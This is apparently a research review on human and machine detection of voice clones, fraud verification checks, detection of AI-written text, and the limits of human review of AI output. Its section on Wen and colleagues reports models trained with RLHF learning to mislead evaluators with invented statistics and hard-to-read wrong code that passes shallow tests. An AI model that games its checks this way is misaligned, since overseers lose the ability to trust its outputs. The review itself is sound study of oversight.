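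These figures are rough because they are medians and each listener judged only about seven pairs of each kind. Many listeners rejected at least one real pair, so a caller who sounds unlike the daughter could still be her, even though the median for real pairs was 100%. Dividing one median by another also doesn't give the ratio for any particular listener.

The listeners didn't know the speakers, and they heard the two clips back to back. A mother has to compare the call with a memory, which is harder, but she knows the voice far better. Kanber's couples recognised their partner in 98.9% of unaltered sentences and mistook the trained voice for their partner in 0.3%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 330 against an ordinary stranger, but the ratio against a clone of the partner is unknown.

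### The value of "it sounds fake"

Players in Müller and Choong's study called 71.2% of fake clips fake, but also 35.9% of real ones. They were therefore about twice as likely to call a fake voice fake as to call a real one fake.

If one call in 1,000 is fake, 100,000 calls include 100 fakes. Listeners with these rates would flag about 71 of the fakes and 35,864 of the genuine calls, so only about one flagged call in 505 would be fake. If one call in ten is fake, about 18% of flagged calls would be fake. A verdict of "real" is slightly more useful in that case, because it lowers the chance that the call is fake from 10% to about 4.8%.

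When a clone is good, a listener's verdict of "real" or "fake" is almost uninformative. Listeners in the October 2024 experiments judged 42% of clones and 38% of human recordings to be synthetic. If one phone call in ten were fake, a "fake" verdict from these listeners would raise the probability that a call was fake from 10% to only about 11%.

Nobody knows what share of calls to an ordinary phone uses a synthetic voice, but it is probably much closer to one in 1,000 than to one in ten. At that rate, someone who hung up on every caller who sounded artificial would mostly hang up on real people.

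### How detectors work

Sun and colleagues divide detectors into two broad types. Signal-based detectors look for acoustic traces of the synthesis software, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound wave or patterns left by a particular vocoder. They are fast and don't need a transcript, but compression, noise and re-recording can hide the traces. Phonetic detectors examine speech patterns such as how long each sound lasts and how the pitch moves. These patterns are harder to fake, but the detectors need an accurate transcript and work badly on short or noisy clips.

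Many current detectors build on a large network that has learned the general structure of speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, XLS-R, which learned from 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in many languages. It converts a clip into a set of numbers, and a smaller network trained on clips labelled real or fake turns those numbers into a score.

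A detector trained on labelled clips can learn to use any difference between the real and fake ones, including accidents of how researchers collected them. For example, the fakes in a collection may have different silences around the speech. A detector that relies on those silences will do very well on that collection and badly elsewhere.

### Why they fail on unfamiliar fakes

Singh and his co-authors, who work for a company that sells detection, generated 12,000 clips with three text-to-speech systems of different designs. Detectors that worked on one design could fail on another. The researchers suggest that each design leaves its own traces, so a detector trained on one kind may miss another. For example, a system that builds speech from a limited set of audio codes may leave rounding errors, while another may leave overly regular patterns in the phase.

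In *RVCBench* (2026), a widely used detector called AASIST was right on 99.8% of clips in the test of one cloning system and 43.2% in the test of another. Newer systems were not always harder to detect. For the three systems that appeared in two versions, the detectors did at least as well on the higher-numbered version.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* from Podonos, a company that evaluates speech software. It uses 4,524 short English clips in six file formats, half of them real and half from about 25 text-to-speech and cloning systems. Podonos keeps the answers private and scores each detector at its normal threshold. In June 2026, four of the 16 detectors classified more than 95% of clips correctly, but none of the nine open-source detectors exceeded 63%, even those trained on newer collections of fakes.

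Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that 13 of 28 detectors had scored above 95% by late October. Two versions of their company's detector, ARCAS, led with 99.93%, or three errors each. A downloadable model called pellav2 reached 95.8%, so a detector doesn't have to be secret to work well. The top-ranked detector had changed three times in five releases.

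The leading detectors may be less accurate than the benchmark suggests, for two reasons. Companies see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so weak results may never appear. The real clips come from three public collections of studio recordings and audiobooks, and a detector could have learned what those collections sound like, which wouldn't help it judge a stranger's voicemail.

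Accuracy alone can also make a detector look worse than it is. One open model, NII AntiDeepfake, scored 70.5%, barely above the 68.7% of Müller and Choong's players. But it caught 41.4% of fakes while flagging only 0.4% of real clips. On the bell-curve model, this gives a d′ of about 2.4, compared with 0.92 for the players, and a better threshold could have raised its accuracy to nearly 90%. *DetectZoo* (2026) found that what appears to be the same model had an equal error rate of only 1.2% on an older collection of fakes from the internet. Part of the apparent drop in performance on the newer clips may come from a threshold that no longer suited them.

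Fakes that people have circulated are harder to detect. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), open-source detectors lost about 48% of their AUROC on audio collected in 2024, which would take a nearly perfect score close to chance. The best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time. Both detectors and cloning software have improved since then.

### Phone calls, noise and partial edits

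Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested detectors on calls much closer to real fraud. Eighty people phoned call-centre agents and acted out genuine and fraudulent calls, improvising around a script. For the fraudulent calls they used synthetic voices, either fed directly into the phone or played to it through a loudspeaker.

The Microsoft researchers compared systems at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best all-round system caught 88.2% of the fakes fed into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Both figures are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. Playing a fake aloud adds the acoustics of the room and the loudspeaker, which may mask some of the traces the software left.

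Detectors trained only on ordinary research collections and raw synthetic speech did much worse. Adding about 70,000 clips that had passed through a real phone call helped more on the realistic calls than adding several hundred thousand clips processed with parts of speech-synthesis software. When trained on all the data, a network with under four million parameters caught 89.4% of the fakes that were fed in directly, slightly more than a network almost 90 times its size. A bank choosing a detector should therefore ask whether it was trained on audio from real phone calls.

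Podonos has prepared telephone versions of its clips but had published no results for them by November 2026. On a separate collection, Selvarajan and colleagues report that ARCAS was right at least 99.69% of the time under each of 12 compression and telephone conditions. This suggests that the best detectors can stay accurate despite compression, but the tests didn't include a fraudster holding a loudspeaker to a phone.

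Courts receive recordings in worse condition. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, Univaso and San Segundo (2025) first trained a simple detector on average measurements of the sound spectrum. When tested on clips from the collection it had trained on, 98% of those it labelled cloned were cloned. On 24 clips from another collection, only 50% were, because the detector labelled almost every clip cloned, including 11 of the 12 genuine recordings.

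They then tested a commercial detector, Hive, on clones of one Argentinian man. Hive correctly identified all his genuine sentences and gave most clones a high probability of being fake. But when they added other people's voices in the background of one clone, the probability fell from 100% to 5%, and louder voices reduced it to zero. Severe distortion from an overloaded recording had the same effect. Music and hiss made little difference. The study used one speaker and altered only one clip, so it can show that such failures happen but not how often.

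Software that compares speakers can't replace a synthetic-speech detector. In the same study, the equal error rate of a comparison system used in Argentine forensic laboratories rose from 6% to 20% when the recordings included cloned voices. An expert asked whether two voices match should first check whether both are human.

A fraudster may need to edit only part of a real recording, such as changing "don't pay" to "pay". Many detectors, including some of Delgado's, average information over the whole clip before giving one score, so two synthetic seconds in a 20-second recording may barely affect the score. Scoring short stretches separately would help to find the edit, but each stretch is another chance for a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per stretch, ten independent stretches would produce a false alarm in almost 10% of genuine recordings. People struggle with partial edits too.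 *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites an accuracy of 16% for partly fake speech, the lowest in its review of listening studies.

### What a detector's warning is worth

The table shows how strongly a verdict of "fake" counts as evidence in several of these tests, and what share of flagged calls would be fake at two base rates.

| Who or what judged | Fakes caught | Real voices flagged | Likelihood ratio of "fake" | Flagged calls that are fake, if 1 in 1,000 is | Flagged calls that are fake, if 1 in 10 is |
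|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners, Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 35.9% | 2 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Reality Defender, Podonos clips | 96.4% | 53.7% | 1.8 | 0.2% | 17% |
| NII AntiDeepfake, Podonos clips | 41.4% | 0.4% | About 100 | 9% | 92% |
| ARCAS, Podonos clips | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 50% | 99% |
| Delgado and colleagues, fed into the phone | 88.2% | 1% | 88 | 8% | 91% |
| Delgado and colleagues, through a loudspeaker | 76.3% | 1% | 76 | 7% | 89% |

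The detectors' main advantage is that most of them rarely flag real voices as fake. The exception is Reality Defender, a commercial detector that caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged more than half of the real clips it accepted for analysis, so its warning was no better evidence of a fake than a listener's.

Even a good detector mostly flags genuine callers when fakes are rare. If one call in 1,000 were fake, Delgado's system would flag about 12 calls for every fake it caught among those fed into the phone. A bank could reasonably ask those 12 callers for further proof of identity, but it would be wrong to treat them all as criminals. This estimate assumes a 1% false alarm rate, which is a target chosen for comparison. A bank has to fix its threshold in advance, and its false alarm rate may drift as phones and cloning tools change.

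### Do people and machines do better together?

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested people working with a machine detector on voices altered by an older conversion system. In most clips the speaker was attempting a vocal task, such as whispering or talking over music. Ninety-one people judged whether each clip was real, then saw the machine's verdict and could change their answer. They knew the machine was about 88% accurate.

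| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who had seen the machine's verdict | 79.4% |
| People, with the machine overriding them when it was more confident | 84.5% |
| Machine alone | 87.7% |

People did better with the machine's help, but every arrangement that included people scored below the machine alone. This was so even though different vocal tasks were revealing for people and for machines, whose strengths Mittal and colleagues describe as complementary. The benefit of the override system is that people still made 56% of the decisions, which is a reason to prefer it only if human control has value of its own.

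Listeners gave the machine too little weight. When the two disagreed, the machine was right in 1,720 cases and wrong in 726, so a listener with no other information should have switched to its verdict every time. Listeners had only some sense of when to trust it, switching in 45% of the cases where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. The published counts imply that always accepting the machine's verdict would have been right about 84.5% of the time on these clips, the same as the override system. Giving reasons for the verdict made no significant difference.

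In principle, a listener's opinion could still add information. If a detector and a listener make unrelated errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. For a call flagged by Delgado's system, with an 8% chance of being fake, a listener as good as Müller and Choong's players would raise that chance to about 15% by agreeing or lower it to about 4% by disagreeing. The listener's opinion should therefore adjust the detector's result slightly and almost never overturn it.

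Müller and Choong suggest sending people the clips that a detector is unsure about, but they did not test this. People may be unsure about the same clips, since systems that generate speech piece by piece were the hardest for their detector and the second hardest for their players.

The vocal tasks helped listeners more than the machine's verdict did. People were right on 52.2% of ordinary sentences, but on 84.9% when the speaker cupped a hand over their mouth and 89.2% when they spoke over instrumental music. Each task took about six seconds, and most of the volunteers who recorded the tasks were willing to do them. Passing is some evidence that a caller isn't using live voice conversion, but it is no evidence that they are the right person, since a human impostor could pass too. Tasks also go out of date. Six of the nine from an earlier experiment no longer worked against the converter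 that Mittal's team used, and conversion has improved since.

### Calling back, code words and personal questions

An independent-channel check confirms a request by a route that the requester doesn't control. The simplest version is to hang up and call the person on a saved number. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) bases a security policy for organisations on such checks, because a fraudster would have to compromise two channels at once.

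A familiar name on an incoming call proves little, because anyone can fake the number. Calling the person to confirm the request is a better check, because an outgoing call normally reaches whoever controls the number. It can still fail if a criminal has stolen the phone, diverted the line or moved the number to another SIM card. The check is useless if the number came from the suspicious caller, and it can't expose a real manager who is dishonest or has been deceived.

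Suppose one request in ten is an impersonation, fraudsters can intercept one call-back in 1,000, and 95% of genuine callers answer and confirm. A confirmed call-back then lowers the chance of impersonation from 10% to about 0.01%, while recognising a voice that could be a clone lowers it only to 8.5%. The interception and confirmation rates are invented, but interception would have to be very common before recognising the voice became better evidence than a call-back.

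Whether to call back should depend on the request, not on how the caller sounds. With an 8.5% chance of fraud, a $10,000 transfer carries an expected loss of $850. Even if only one such request in 1,000 used a clone, the expected loss after a voice match would be about $8, probably still enough to justify a two-minute call.

Xavier supports the policy with reasoning and fraud cases. In 2020, for example, a bank manager approved a $35 million transfer after a call that used a company director's cloned voice. Such cases suggest where a call-back might have helped, but they don't show how often people would call back while a supposed relative was crying or a manager was demanding payment. If nobody answers the call-back, the person still faces the same decision.

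A shared code word can help because it works on any phone, but it proves only that the caller knows the word. A fraudster may learn it from a hacked family chat or by overhearing it, and a frightened relative may forget it. If 80% of genuine relatives remember the word and 1% of fraudsters know it, the right word lowers a 10% chance of fraud to about 0.1%, while a wrong answer raises it to only about 35%. It is therefore sensible to check a caller who forgets the word in some other way before sending money, rather than abandon them.

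*You Creep! It Really Worked!* did not test code words in its staged calls, although the participants favoured them. Xavier suggests that companies use one-time codes or ask the requester to approve a notification on their own phone. A stolen code soon expires, but fraudsters can trick people into reading one out or wear them down with repeated notifications.

Questions that only the real person could answer need no preparation, but many families would choose poor ones, since social media may reveal a pet's name or where somebody went on holiday. A small private event that nobody wrote about is a better subject. The listener must also avoid giving hints, which is difficult when they already believe the caller. Mittal and colleagues recommend personal questions as a simple precaution for people whose relatives might be impersonated, but they warn that targeted attacks can get past the knowledge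 checks companies use. Their experiment tested vocal tasks and did not measure how often questions succeed.

### Two-person approval

A second employee's approval of a payment proves only that two people accepted it. If both listen to the same call and each independently accepts 83.3% of clones, both will accept 69% of them. But a clone that fools one is probably more likely to fool the other, so the true figure could be close to 83%.

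The rule is much more useful if the second person checks something else. They could call the manager on a saved number, compare the account details with an earlier invoice or ask why the payment can't wait. The caller also hasn't spent the last 20 minutes persuading the second person.

A 2024 case from Hong Kong shows the risk of relying on the number of people who seem to confirm a request. An employee authorised transfers of about $25.6 million after a video conference in which, according to Xavier, all the other participants were deepfakes. Several colleagues seemed to have confirmed the request, but all the confirmation came through one channel, which the fraudsters controlled. A rule requiring a second approver could fail in the same way if that person joined the same meeting.

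### Warnings during calls

Phone networks and apps already label some calls "Scam Likely", and networks can verify that a call comes from the number it displays. The labels are sometimes wrong, and verifying the number doesn't show that the caller is honest. Newer software on the phone checks calls for patterns typical of scams, such as a caller who claims to be from a bank and asks someone to move money to keep it safe. This could catch a scam whatever voice the caller uses, but the software has to monitor private conversations, and a real relative who urgently needs money might trigger the same warning.

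Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings on 72 Americans, half of them legally blind. The participants had signed up for an interview about unwanted communication. The day before it, the researchers called them unannounced with a recorded scam about either interest rates or Social Security. A third heard no warning, a third heard that the call was likely a scam, and a third heard that warning with a reason, such as that banks never pressure customers to make changes by phone.

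Only two people pressed "one" as the recording asked, and both had received the warning with a reason. One had trouble with a screen reader. The other believed the warning and wanted to waste the scammer's time. None of the 24 people assigned to receive no warning complied, so the experiment had no compliance for a warning to reduce. (With 24 people, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.)

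Many participants never heard the warning live because they let the call go to voicemail. In the interest-rate version, all ten people who answered and heard a warning hung up, but so did the three who answered without one. Several participants said they hung up because of the warning, and both groups liked the warning that included an explanation. These results are useful for designing warnings, but they don't establish that warnings prevent fraud.

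The scams were also crude recordings from unknown numbers. A person who thinks they are talking to their son has a much stronger reason to ignore a warning. Even explicit warnings did not protect everyone in the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues. Fraudsters could also imitate the warnings, for example by opening a call with a recording that says the caller is verified. In Sharevski's pilot tests, participants worried that a warning asking them to press a button might seem like part of the scam.

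### Watermarks and signed recordings

A watermark is a pattern that speech software adds to its output, too faint to hear but detectable by a matching program. Finding one is strong evidence that at least part of a recording is synthetic, provided the program rarely gives false alarms. A watermark doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, since audiobook publishers and people who have lost their voices may use the same software.

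The absence of a watermark means much less. Suppose half of all cloned calls come from services that add watermarks, and the program finds 90% of them. If one call in ten is a clone, finding no watermark lowers the chance that a call is cloned only from 10% to about 5.8%. Criminals can choose software that doesn't add a watermark, or run an open model and remove the step that does. If they all did this, finding no watermark would provide no evidence. Compression, background noise and re-recording can also damage the pattern. Sun and colleagues describe watermarks and records of a file's origin as safeguards that developers are still exploring.

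Signing instead marks recordings that someone wants others to trust. The recording device or publisher computes a short digital summary of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This could reveal changes to a politician's published speech, or show that a police interview recording is the file the officer saved.

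A valid signature doesn't show what happened before the device made the recording. If a fraudster plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker, an untampered recorder will sign it like any other sound. A missing or broken signature is also weak evidence of fakery, because most people's calls and voicemails are unsigned and a messaging app can break a signature by compressing the file, even if the words are unchanged. A bank that signs its call recordings can prove in court exactly what was said on a call, but it still has to prove who said it.

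## Do people check other kinds of AI output more reliably?

A clone of someone's daughter asking for money is almost certainly part of a fraud, so a listener who detects the clone has also detected the lie. But knowing whether a doctor or an AI system wrote a medical report doesn't tell a reader whether it is correct, because either can be right or wrong. Someone checking the report has to judge both its source and its accuracy, and the voice experiments provide direct evidence only about how well people judge the source.

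People can be better at judging whether a news item is true than whether AI wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly judged the truth of 65.8% of legitimate AI-written items and 75.1% of fake ones, but recognised only 44.6% and 58.6%, respectively, as machine-written. They may have recognised more of the fake items partly because they treated falsehood as a sign of AI, a habit that would tend to make readers credit accurate AI text to a person. The fake items could also have been worse imitations of human writing.

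### Ordinary readers and viewers

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI system had written profiles for job, dating and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them the right answer after each judgment made almost no difference.

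The AI profiles did contain clues. Another 1,300 people marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. Classifying a profile as AI if at least a third of these readers found it nonsensical or repetitive gave the right answer 58.8% of the time. People judging authorship used these clues too, but cancelled the benefit by also relying on misleading ones. For example, they associated grammatical mistakes and long words with AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. The researchers then selected AI profiles with the features people took as signs of a human writer. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

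The language models in that experiment are very old, but newer ones have not made the task easier for most readers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave human and AI news items almost the same scores for how machine-written they seemed, even when a small, freely available model had produced the text. Their accuracy also fell after about 30 items, but participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, about two each, so this evidence of fatigue must come from a small minority who kept going.

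Professionals often do little better with text from their own field. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Medical school admissions readers correctly judged whether a person or AI wrote personal statements 56% of the time, and surgeons did so for full research manuscripts 54% of the time. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations.

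These results don't show that professionals overlook errors. In one study in the review, running coaches often could not tell an AI system's training plan from an expert's. That is a problem if the plan would injure someone, but the plan may simply have been good.

Ramos concludes that people are better at identifying AI voices than AI text. Accuracy was reliably above chance in all three voice studies, but in only two of 24 text estimates. This comparison may overstate how hard text is to identify, because the analysis treats each reader as a single observation, however many documents they judged. A study with eight readers would need an average accuracy of about 85% to count as better than chance.

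The comparison also doesn't apply to good voice clones. One of the three voice studies, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, had 50 listeners in each group. A group of that size would have to average about 64% to pass Ramos's test. Listeners could reach that average with generic AI voices but were close to guessing with clones, so the review must have used the result for generic voices.

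Results for other media are similar. *As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,276 people on images, audio and video in a format like a news feed. In the version published in 2025, overall accuracy was 51.2%, ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound, with audio at 53.7%. People accepted 64.6% of the authentic items but caught only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which gives a d′ of about 0.09. They mostly answered "real" to both kinds. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), which surveyed more than 3,000 people, found average accuracy below 50% for images and no higher than 60% for any other medium.

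In Cooke's study, participants who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those unfamiliar with it, so self-reported familiarity gave no useful advantage.

### Readers who recognise AI text

Some people identify AI-written text far more reliably than any group of listeners identifies synthetic speech. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine native English speakers to judge whether nonfiction articles were AI-written. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

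| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly called AI | d′ | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used AI for writing | 56.7% | About 52% | About 0.1 | 4.03 |
| Five who often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 3.3% | About 3.3 | 4.39 |

In the voice experiments where people judged one clip at a time, the highest d′ was about 1.2. The five frequent users had no training or feedback from the researchers, and their pay suggests they spent about four to eight minutes on each article. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles they judged, which included some that the researchers had paraphrased or altered to sound more human.

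Five people are too few to show how common this skill is. The first stood out in a trial by scoring almost perfectly, and the researchers then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The frequent users knew which words language models overused at the time, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the other readers were suspicious of any fancy word. The frequent users also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, while the others, like many of Jakesch's participants, believed the opposite. Confidence didn't distinguish the two groups, because readers who did little better than chance still rated their confidence at four out of five.

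### Why experience helps more with text

Frequent chatbot users probably learn to recognize AI text from examples they know are AI-written. Someone who asks for drafts every day sees the same patterns repeatedly. Most people, however, seldom find out that a voice they heard was synthetic. Hashmi and colleagues note that most deepfake studies record only people's first judgments, so they reveal little about the possible effects of longer practice.

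A short lesson doesn't seem to provide the same practice. Feedback during the experiment did not help Jakesch's participants, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The frequent AI users who heard Heiding's scam calls did no better than other listeners, but people can use a chatbot every day without hearing it speak. A fairer test would recruit people who generate synthetic speech for a living.

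Readers can also go back to a suspicious phrase or notice that three paragraphs end the same way, whereas someone on a phone call hears an odd pause only once. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because listeners in Mai's study could replay clips, and those who did so more often were no more accurate.

The type of imitation may matter more. The language models in Russell's study wrote in their usual style, which the experts had learned. A voice clone copies a particular person, so it is more like text that imitates a particular author. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave three language models five passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style. The Decoder reports that three commercial detectors missed about 13% of these imitations on average, but at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text.

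Further training can hide AI's usual style more thoroughly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), researchers trained ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works. This removed habits such as frequent clichés, and readers with creative writing degrees preferred the AI's imitations to those by expert human writers. The readers were choosing the better text rather than trying to detect AI, but the result suggests that such training could remove many of the clues experienced readers use.

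### Have newer models caught up with these readers?

Russell's experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, all from 2024. No published study seems to have tested such readers on models from 2026.

After the change to o1-Pro, four of the five experts still caught at least 90% of the model's articles, although their comments show that they had to look more closely. The fifth had caught 93.3% of the paraphrased articles from GPT-4o, but caught only 16.7% of those from o1-Pro and none of those the researchers had altered to sound human. This expert had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The failure did not show in the majority vote, but it would have been serious if this expert had been working alone.

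Detection software has had similar trouble with new models. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram classified 66% of GPT-5.4's research abstracts as fully human-written soon after the model's release, but it improved markedly after an update in May 2026. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged at most a quarter of the passages that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for mathematical papers.

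Despite these failures, recent AI text still contains clues that distinguish it from human text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested language models as detectors on more than 36,000 documents of many kinds. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 did about equally well (one of the researchers works for its developer). The study did not test whether people can see these clues.

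A reader without much experience of AI text would now judge more accurately by asking one of these models than by guessing. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues think that asking a model would have been reasonable a few months later. The models also quote the phrases they rely on, so a reader can at least see the reasons for a verdict.

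Many documents, however, combine human and AI work. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written only 81% of the time. These documents include a set in which AI typically changed just 2% of the words, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call those AI-written.

### Checking whether an answer is right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people notice wrong answers. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain errors, this training can reward the model for making them.

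In the reading task, 35 evaluators each had three minutes to decide whether an AI system had chosen the correct one of two answers to a question about a long passage. The system also argued for its answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers compared answers before and after this kind of training.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
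|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Other arguments were more consistent than before but still defended the wrong answer.

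Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students put slightly more effort into the later programs, spending 558 seconds on average, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests.

The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available instead of training it directly on people's ratings. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward approximated people's judgments fairly well, but the experiment most directly shows what happens when a model is trained against a superficial check and people then use a similar one.

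The evaluators' confidence was also misleading. After the model was trained, people accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence in the reading task. In the programming task, they mainly accepted more wrong answers that they were 75% sure of, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%", so these figures are not reliable probabilities.

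The time limits make the reading results a poor guide to careful review. The passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only about three. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect could be quite different today. A more lasting result is that models misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded them for correct answers, so the problem came more from training on a flawed check than from training itself.

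People also established the right answers that Wen and colleagues used to score the evaluators. With no time limit, three to five people worked on each reading question, and people wrote an average of 34 tests for each program. So people can check both kinds of work well when they have enough time and use it to gather evidence.

A reader can return to the passage for a missed sentence, and a programmer can try an unusual input to see whether the program fails. Someone judging a voice can't make an equivalent check just by listening for longer, because a clip contains only so much audible information, but they can call the supposed speaker back.

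### Judging work that has no answer key

A research plan is harder to check than a program because nobody can test it before doing the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to judge proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

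At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal from a pair only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. This does not prove that they judged badly, because Claude had written both proposals in answer to the same question, and many pairs may have been similar in quality.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
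| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

The table compares each preference with those of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. But researchers who were still very confident afterwards agreed fairly often with researchers outside their discussion, so confidence predicted agreement better after discussion than before it. Voice listeners' confidence was much less useful, but most of them never had to defend an answer to someone who disagreed. Future studies could usefully test whether discussion makes their confidence more informative too.

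The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues found that people disagreed for several reasons, including different views on whether a technique would work and misreadings of a proposal. Discussion can quickly correct a misreading, but it may not settle disagreements about what makes research valuable.

The researchers then built a test from 92 pairs in which one person preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. These pairs were chosen because the difference seemed clear, so the human figure would be too high for proposals in general.

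These percentages measure agreement, not correctness. Experts can share a mistaken view, and a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right. Finding out would require carrying out the proposals to see which produced useful results.

The researchers also worked quickly. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the online version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The figures therefore show how well experienced people agree after a brief review, and their agreement might be different after a day of reading the relevant papers.

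### Combining people with AI

In all these experiments, people judged AI output without knowing the right answer. A person and an AI system can also work on a task together, in the hope that each corrects the other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

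Combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions but showed more promise in creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024). A separate MIT Sloan article reports that they were also more likely to succeed on tasks that people did better than AI. When people were worse than the AI, giving them the final decision reduced accuracy. One such task was spotting fake reviews, which the AI alone did correctly 73% of the time (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*).

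When a person checks the answers of a more accurate AI system, the result can be worse than the system's answers alone. Suppose the system answers 73 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the person overrules 10 of its 27 mistakes but also 20 of its correct answers. The score falls to 73 + 10 − 20 = 63, even though the person caught more than a third of the mistakes. To improve the score, the person must overrule more wrong answers than right ones, which is difficult when most of the answers are right. Mittal's listeners had this problem when they could see a detector's verdict on a voice.

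The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, a governance research site. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, there are now more tasks where the outcome would be worse if a person made the final decision, although people may also have become better at working with AI.

People can still contribute when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding a person to a group of models.

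Those groups pooled diagnoses from people and machines. They did not ask a doctor to decide whether to accept an AI system's diagnosis. A doctor who sees the machine's answer first may be swayed into making the same mistake. That would make the doctor's opinion less useful to the group, because its value came from people and machines making different mistakes.

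## What can a human check on AI be trusted to do?

People often can't tell a good voice clone from a real voice, and feeling sure is little help. It is tempting to conclude that people can't check AI output in general, but the argument needs several premises to get that far:

1. The person checking sees only the finished output.
2. The system that produced it gets better at producing what checkers accept.
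3. The checker has no separate way to find out whether the output is right.
4. Mistakes rarely come to light, so checkers don't learn how far to trust their own judgment.
5. Therefore, when a person approves an output without other help, the approval is weak evidence that the output is right.

Spotting a fake and spotting an error are different skills, but the argument requires only that people doing one are in a similar position to people doing the other. Whether they are depends on what they are checking.

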